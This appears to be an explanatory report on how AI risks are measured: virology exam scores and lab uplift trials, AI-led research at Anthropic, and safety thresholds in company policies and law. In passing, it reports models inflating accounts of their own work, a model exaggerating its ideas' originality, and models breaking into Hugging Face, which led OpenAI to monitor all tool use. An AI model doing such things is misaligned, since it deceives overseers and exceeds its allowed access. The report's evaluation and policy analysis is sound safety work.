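An AI system can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on a computer. To make a biological weapon, someone also has to obtain materials, handle living cells and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. AI mostly contributes advice and designs, so the danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

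A written exam therefore overstates the danger if people can't turn correct answers into laboratory work. But it understates the danger if the attackers already have a laboratory and lack only a design, or if AI helps with something the exam doesn't cover, such as managing a months-long project.

### Exam scores in virology

One of the most widely used exams is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Test-takers troubleshoot laboratory work, often from a photograph, and the test's creators tried to write questions whose answers nobody could look up. Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

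| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | 22% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

The scores for o1, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from a public tracker, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Mythos Preview's score comes from *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on that model, and Mythos 5.1's comes from Anthropic.

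Models have been well ahead of the experts since at least December 2024. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields. The format makes the lead look larger than it is, because test-takers get credit for a question only if they pick out every correct answer. If each question listed five statements and test-takers judged them independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would score 22%, and someone right about 90% would score 59%.

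Over two years, virology scores have risen along with general ability, as we would expect from the correlations between general scores and hazard tests. Among models of similar age, general ability predicts virology scores less well. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did very well on the Cybench hacking challenges but scored 40% on the VCT, lower than o3, which was released five months earlier.

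VCT scores have hardly moved since April 2026. Mythos 5 scored 59%, a point above its successor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is about three points above Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These results don't prove that virology ability has stalled while general ability improves, because Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT, and the update alone changed some models' scores by three or four percentage points.

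Results on other exams are similar. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61% for a new model, Beam, on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of 13 models. Human experts scored 31%. SecureBio now combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI, so researchers can check whether a model's ability in biology is ahead of its general ability.

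### Novices on paper and in the laboratory

AI helps novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people without a biology background on eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval, 2.6 to 6.9), and on some tests they beat experts. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting full use of the models.

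CSIS describes another study in which non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

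The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

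The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant, and it leaves out people who quit or missed too many sessions. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, even though few in either group finished.

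So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't rule out the ratio of about 2.25 that the forecasters expected.

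The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

### What the null result means for newer models

The absolute success rate is better evidence than the comparison between the groups. About 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a working laboratory and all the supplies. Mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials and connect the separate steps, which the trial did not require.

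Models from late 2026 may help more, because some of the trial's obstacles had little to do with manual skill. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested supplies sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Newer models are better at this kind of computer work. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model set records on three of four knowledge tests and did well at reproducing published biological AI tools.

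Other obstacles may be slower to disappear. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

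A better model might not have changed much for people who didn't know how to use it. Each participant had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyze. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst a leading model could do.

Machines may also take over some of the physical lab work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes how GPT-5 ran experiments in an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, and the project reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. This weakens the assumption that AI will always need skilled human hands, though it doesn't make a beginner with a rented room more dangerous, since few people have access to such a laboratory.

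### What AI adds for trained biologists

An expert can spot a wrong answer and already has many of the manual skills that novices lack. Uplift may therefore matter more for experts than for novices. Developers have begun to test expert uplift, mostly through written plans.

In Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview, participants who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. *Section 2* gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The improvement was large, though published summaries differ on the exact averages. A plan with four critical mistakes would probably still fail unless someone corrected them.

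Anthropic also had experts in biology and chemistry try to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower, despite its higher general score. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

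A separate exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with a plant-disease specialist did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only five teams and none worked without AI.

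The next model, Mythos 5.2, saved experts more time. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report, in which graders estimated that teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 scores 174 on the ECI, and Opus 5.5 scores 169. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still exaggerated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably isn't a major new danger, but doubts that this method would reveal in advance when a model becomes one.

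Newer tests measure scientific judgment more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself. Such tests are closer than exams to what a research team needs, although a simulation can't reproduce everything that goes wrong in a real laboratory.

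Developers are being cautious while the evidence is unclear. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High for biological and chemical risk under its safety policy. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training build known weapons, but it applies the safeguards meant for a model that could. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

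### Models that only do biology

Biological design models pose a different problem for the broad measures. They learn from DNA, protein sequences or molecular structures instead of ordinary text, and most can't write an email or solve an arithmetic problem. The best-known one, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins and contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A system like this would score close to zero for cognitive breadth. Its wage share would also be tiny, since life scientists earn less than half a percent of US wages and it does only part of their work. It can't take most of the tests behind the ECI, so it has no meaningful ECI score.

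These models can still do things that few people can. In work published in August 2026, researchers used specialized models to write thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that the project required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. The result is therefore weak evidence that novices could make a weapon, but it suggests that AI could help a well-equipped laboratory design biological systems that do not exist in nature.

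Turning a design into physical DNA remains a barrier. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. The US government published a framework for this screening in 2023, but an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. How well screening works affects the danger at least as much as a small improvement in a model does, and no capability score includes it.

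General models are starting to do some of the design work themselves. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed through reasoning and ordinary computer code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes the first experiment, in which the model designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached, including at least one for every target.

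That is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, though the two studies' targets may not have been equally difficult. OpenAI still relied on specialized models to supply the proteins' sequences and choose which designs to test, so GPT-6.2 replaced only one stage of the specialized process.

The second experiment had higher success rates, but the model was redesigning parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins, which is probably easier than inventing new ones. In one set, 128 of 182 new sequences attached to their targets (70%), and in another, 179 of 272 did (66%).

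On MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the unreleased model's advantage in a laboratory. None of these results involved weapons, and proteins that attach to a chosen target are common starting points for medicines. But the results show that a developer can't assume a general model lacks specialized design skills.

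A general model can make specialized software more accessible without replacing it. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in SecureBio's tests of multi-step protein-design work. Someone who once needed a computational biologist to run such tools might now be able to ask an AI agent instead, if its safeguards allowed the request.

### What the measures would have told an observer

The ECI rose 24 points from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, and from that alone one could reasonably have expected more help with biology. That expectation was right about exams and the time AI saves experts, but it was a poor guide to whether beginners could finish laboratory work, because no comparable trial has measured how their success changed as general scores rose.

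The ten-ability AGI score would have given less warning. GPT-4 already had full marks for natural science in 2023, so later models could not score higher there, and a gain in reasoning or memory would not have indicated a risk in biology specifically.

The wage share would have barely moved even if AI had learned to do all of a biologist's computer work. A detailed rating of tasks, such as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's, could still have been useful, because it separates designing an experiment from carrying it out by hand. It would have correctly suggested that the models of 2025 could not do the laboratory work alone. But attackers need help only with the steps that none of them can do, and a total of wages doesn't show which steps those are.

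Direct tests gave conflicting answers. A warning based on expert-level exam scores would have come by December 2024, well before the laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. In cybersecurity, by contrast, forecasts tended to be late. The trial was more realistic than the exams but slower. Its results appeared six months after it ended, by which time the models it had tested were no longer the best available.

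Only a direct test would have identified a dangerous biological design model, and only if someone had thought to test it. General scores could become somewhat more useful as general models learn to run specialized tools, because a rise in the score would then also mean that more people could use those tools. The scores would still miss a new design model that an expert could run without help from a general model.

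## Measuring how much AI research AI can do

Computer and information research scientists earn only about 0.05% of US wages, but automating their work could matter more than automating all office work. It could speed up progress in every other AI ability, including hacking and biology, through the feedback loop in Davidson's model.

Developers already use both approaches to measure how much AI research AI can do. The labor approach measures how much of the researchers' work AI does, and the benchmark approach measures how fast the models' general scores are rising. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, uses both in a single threshold.

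### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold for automated research and development (R&D) covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, which it finds easier to assess. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. This is like a wage-share measure that counts only one kind of worker at one company. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $5 billion would pass. Models that did only 95% of the work would fail, even though the researchers could then spend all their time on the other 5% and direct up to twenty times as much work as before.

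The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect general capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

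Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic has changed the wording several times. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that readers could take the February text to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April it specified that only the models' progress counts. In July it added that the condition is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. If chips ran short while AI took over most of the research, progress might stay at its old pace, which Anthropic would not count as an acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

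### How much of the work Claude does

In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate comes closer than any exposure rating to measuring the share of an occupation's work that AI does, because it concerns actual work at a company.

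But the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and AI judges can be far too generous, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects. A constant bias would distort the rise since February less than the 26% itself, but newer models may write more persuasive accounts of what they did, which could increase the bias. The threshold also concerns what Claude is capable of, and the figure only measures the work it actually led. Having led a quarter of the work is little evidence of whether Claude could lead the hardest quarter.

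Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), citing a securities filing, reports that Claude's share had risen to over 90% and that output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

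Anthropic's research is very unlikely to have become 45 times as fast. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were a real benefit, but without Claude the company would probably have tolerated the errors.

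### What staff surveys can show

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

That caution is well founded. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up by METR (2026) estimated that by late 2025 AI reduced task time by 18% for some of the original programmers and by 4% for newly recruited programmers, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that AI would help most were missing from the follow-up.

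Survey results also depend on the question asked. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Someone who finishes a report in a third of the time may spend the time saved on less important reports.

Anthropic used a much smaller survey, of 16 employees, when it assessed the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had done too well on most tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the employees' opinions in concluding that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but not with the argument for it.

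The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them afterward, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

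In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic also told employees that it would use the results to decide whether to rule out a higher level of risk, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone to change an answer. METR accepted the low-risk conclusion mostly because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field.

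METR also objects to asking about replacing staff. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could become dramatically faster while every researcher kept a job, so even a perfect survey on replacing staff could miss the change.

### From productivity to pace

Suppose a research project takes ten days: five of human work and five of waiting for computers to run experiments. If AI makes people four times as productive, their part takes 1.25 days. The experiments still take five, so the project takes 6.25 days, and research is only 1.6 times as fast. The general formula is known in computing as Amdahl's law:

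research speedup = 1 / [(1 − *h*) + *h* / *s*]

Here *h* is the share of the original time that people's work takes, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Things other than waiting for computers can also be bottlenecks. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress, because some progress comes from growth in computing power. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms and computing power each contribute a factor of three a year. If algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast and computing power grows as before, effective compute grows by 3 × 3^1.6, or about 17-fold, in a year. That is 1.3 times the normal pace. Doubling the pace would require 81-fold growth, so without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.

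| How much faster people work | Pace of AI progress if their work took half the time | Pace if it took two-thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 4 times | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 12 times | 1.42 | 1.79 |
| Infinitely | 1.50 | 2.00 |

This formula is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that better or faster thinking can't reduce the need for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a more flexible one, in which labor and computing power for experiments can partly replace each other. If labor and computing power are equally important, the speed of research rises with the square root of labor. Researchers who work four times as fast then double the speed of research, which makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast if algorithms and computing power again contribute equally to it. To double the speed of AI progress, researchers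 would have to work nine times as fast.

Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times for a company that has sustained the faster pace for several months. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold increase from the company's internal models.

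Others give very different answers. Anthropic estimated this spring that doubling AI progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Its March survey found a fourfold gain, so that would mean a fortyfold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that an increase of about five times would be enough if people really did everything faster. As long as the required increase could be anywhere from five to forty times, even surveys that measured productivity perfectly could not show whether progress had doubled.

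### Tests of research ability

If experiments are the bottleneck, it matters whether AI can choose better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this separately from programming. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resistant to hostile prompts. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

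Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding model and the same limits. They compare each AI model with the best expert attempt on the task:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

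A multiplier of 2.3 would shrink the ten-day project's five days of experiments to 2.2, and with human work four times as fast, the whole project would take 3.4 days. Research would then be 2.9 times as fast, and AI progress would almost double. This assumes that the advantage carries over to a leading company's research, which is doubtful because TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip and provide quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

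The trend is more informative than any one model's score. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Recent models therefore seem to have become much faster at reaching good results, without a similar jump in the quality of their best results.

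General scores would also have understated the rise in research ability. Before December 2025, a gain of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corresponded to a multiplier about 1.6 times as high. Since then, the same gain has corresponded to one about 4.5 times as high. The ECI still rose as research ability did, but the relationship between the two changed when it mattered most.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving or invent something really new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this may be due more to the 40-hour tasks than to the AI systems. The best experts had one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check its results: they measured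 how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

Anthropic has tested Claude's research judgment on its own staff's work. It asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. This evidence suggests that Claude is useful as a second opinion but can't yet replace a researcher's judgment.

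Simpler research tests leave little room to measure further progress. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% to nearly 100% in 15 months. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

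An online commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) described the same problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluding that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

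### The trend in general scores

General scores offer a way around saturated tests and unreliable surveys. If AI is speeding up AI research, models should improve faster, whatever the researchers think of their own productivity. Anthropic therefore watches the slope of its internal version of the ECI:

slope ratio = points gained per year recently / points gained per year before

A ratio of 2 corresponds to the doubling in the company's threshold. Most of the range for Mythos Preview, 1.86 to 4.3, is above 2, so the company could hardly have used these numbers alone to rule out a doubling.

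According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers rather than to AI. This was a reasonable view at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Progress had also sped up before, when AI could do little research. Epoch AI found that progress on the public index became 90% faster around April 2024, at about the time reasoning models emerged.

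METR staff later investigated the cause during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate.

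| METR's estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| With other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

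METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times normal, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

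Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The public account is also simpler than the evidence supports. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees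 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

In a securities filing in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. A 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle the question, and neither could modestly better data. Measuring the slope more precisely would not establish its cause either.

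### Which evidence moved first

Code output per engineer at Anthropic rose first, starting in 2025, months before METR's analysis shows faster progress. The rise was nearly useless as an early warning because nobody knew how much code output had to increase before progress would speed up. The slope of the general scores and the TasteVal multiplier both changed between October and December 2025, when Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. Either other causes were responsible at first, as METR suspects, or AI was already helping in ways that a measure of who "led" the work doesn't capture.

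These dates rely partly on hindsight. The bend in the general scores became visible only in April 2026, after Anthropic had built several more models, and Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal in October. The slope will always lag because it reflects the research that went into a model, not the help the model will give with the next one. Labor measures could in principle give an earlier warning, since a company can see who is doing the work before the resulting model exists.

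The slope is the best available evidence of whether AI progress has doubled. It measures progress directly, so nobody has to guess whether the required gain in productivity is fivefold or fortyfold. But the condition also depends on what caused the doubling, which only evidence about who does the research can show. Having people check a random sample of the work that Claude supposedly led would make the 26% estimate much more useful, and would take little work compared with the research itself.

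Evidence for the first condition, full replacement of the research staff, is much weaker. Globaia, summarizing METR's assessment, reports that most of the speedup came from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its own. The same models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, including on experiment design. Progress at Anthropic may therefore have doubled while AI still could not completely replace a single researcher, and a company that tracked only replacement would have missed the speedup.

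Fully replacing human researchers could still matter for whether algorithmic progress sustains itself. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research. They found that progress could sustain itself under most of the model's assumptions if AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, this would happen only under much more favorable assumptions. The last few tasks that people do would then slow the feedback far out of proportion to their share of the work.

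## What each measure implies for safety thresholds

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before is precise enough to justify a closer look at the company's research, but not to justify stopping it. Other capability measures have similar limits. If crossing a threshold only triggers more tests, a false alarm wastes a little time and computing power, but if it triggers safeguards or a halt, both false alarms and misses have serious consequences.

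A simple rule takes both kinds of mistake into account:

act if the chance of danger > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Here *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of missing a dangerous model, assuming that acting in time prevents the harm. If a miss would cost $1 billion, extra tests that cost $1 million are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.1%, while a delay that costs $100 million is worthwhile only above about 9%. If 5% of models with a certain general score turn out to be dangerous, that score justifies extra tests but not a delay.

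In August 2026, when a Critical rating for Astra was still only a possibility, OpenAI tightened security and began to monitor all of the model's tool use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a larger training run until August 28. These precautions use too much computing power and delay training too much for a developer to repeat them every time a general score rises.

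### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could make a biological weapon using laboratory equipment without human help.

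The levels for self-improvement are closer to the broad measures. The High level measures labor. A model reaches it if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the first Critical criterion a leading indicator and the second a lagging one, which fits the evidence from Anthropic.

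In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, measurable risks. An unforeseen or unmeasurable danger has no threshold, though a rise in general scores can still prompt a closer look.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical levels for specific dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company uses general benchmark results, along with model size and other factors, to decide whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to leave a safety margin between assessments. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from dangerous, the company may raise that threshold.

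That flexibility makes sense when a threshold has been triggered too early, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure move its own threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, criticizes the policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

Most other developers with such policies also set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies do this.

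### Legal thresholds

Laws usually start with the computing power used in training, because regulators first need to know which developers to cover. According to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, the EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at about 10^25 operations. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply then assess the specific risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

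California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York adopted California's language in March 2026, and Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws don't set a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

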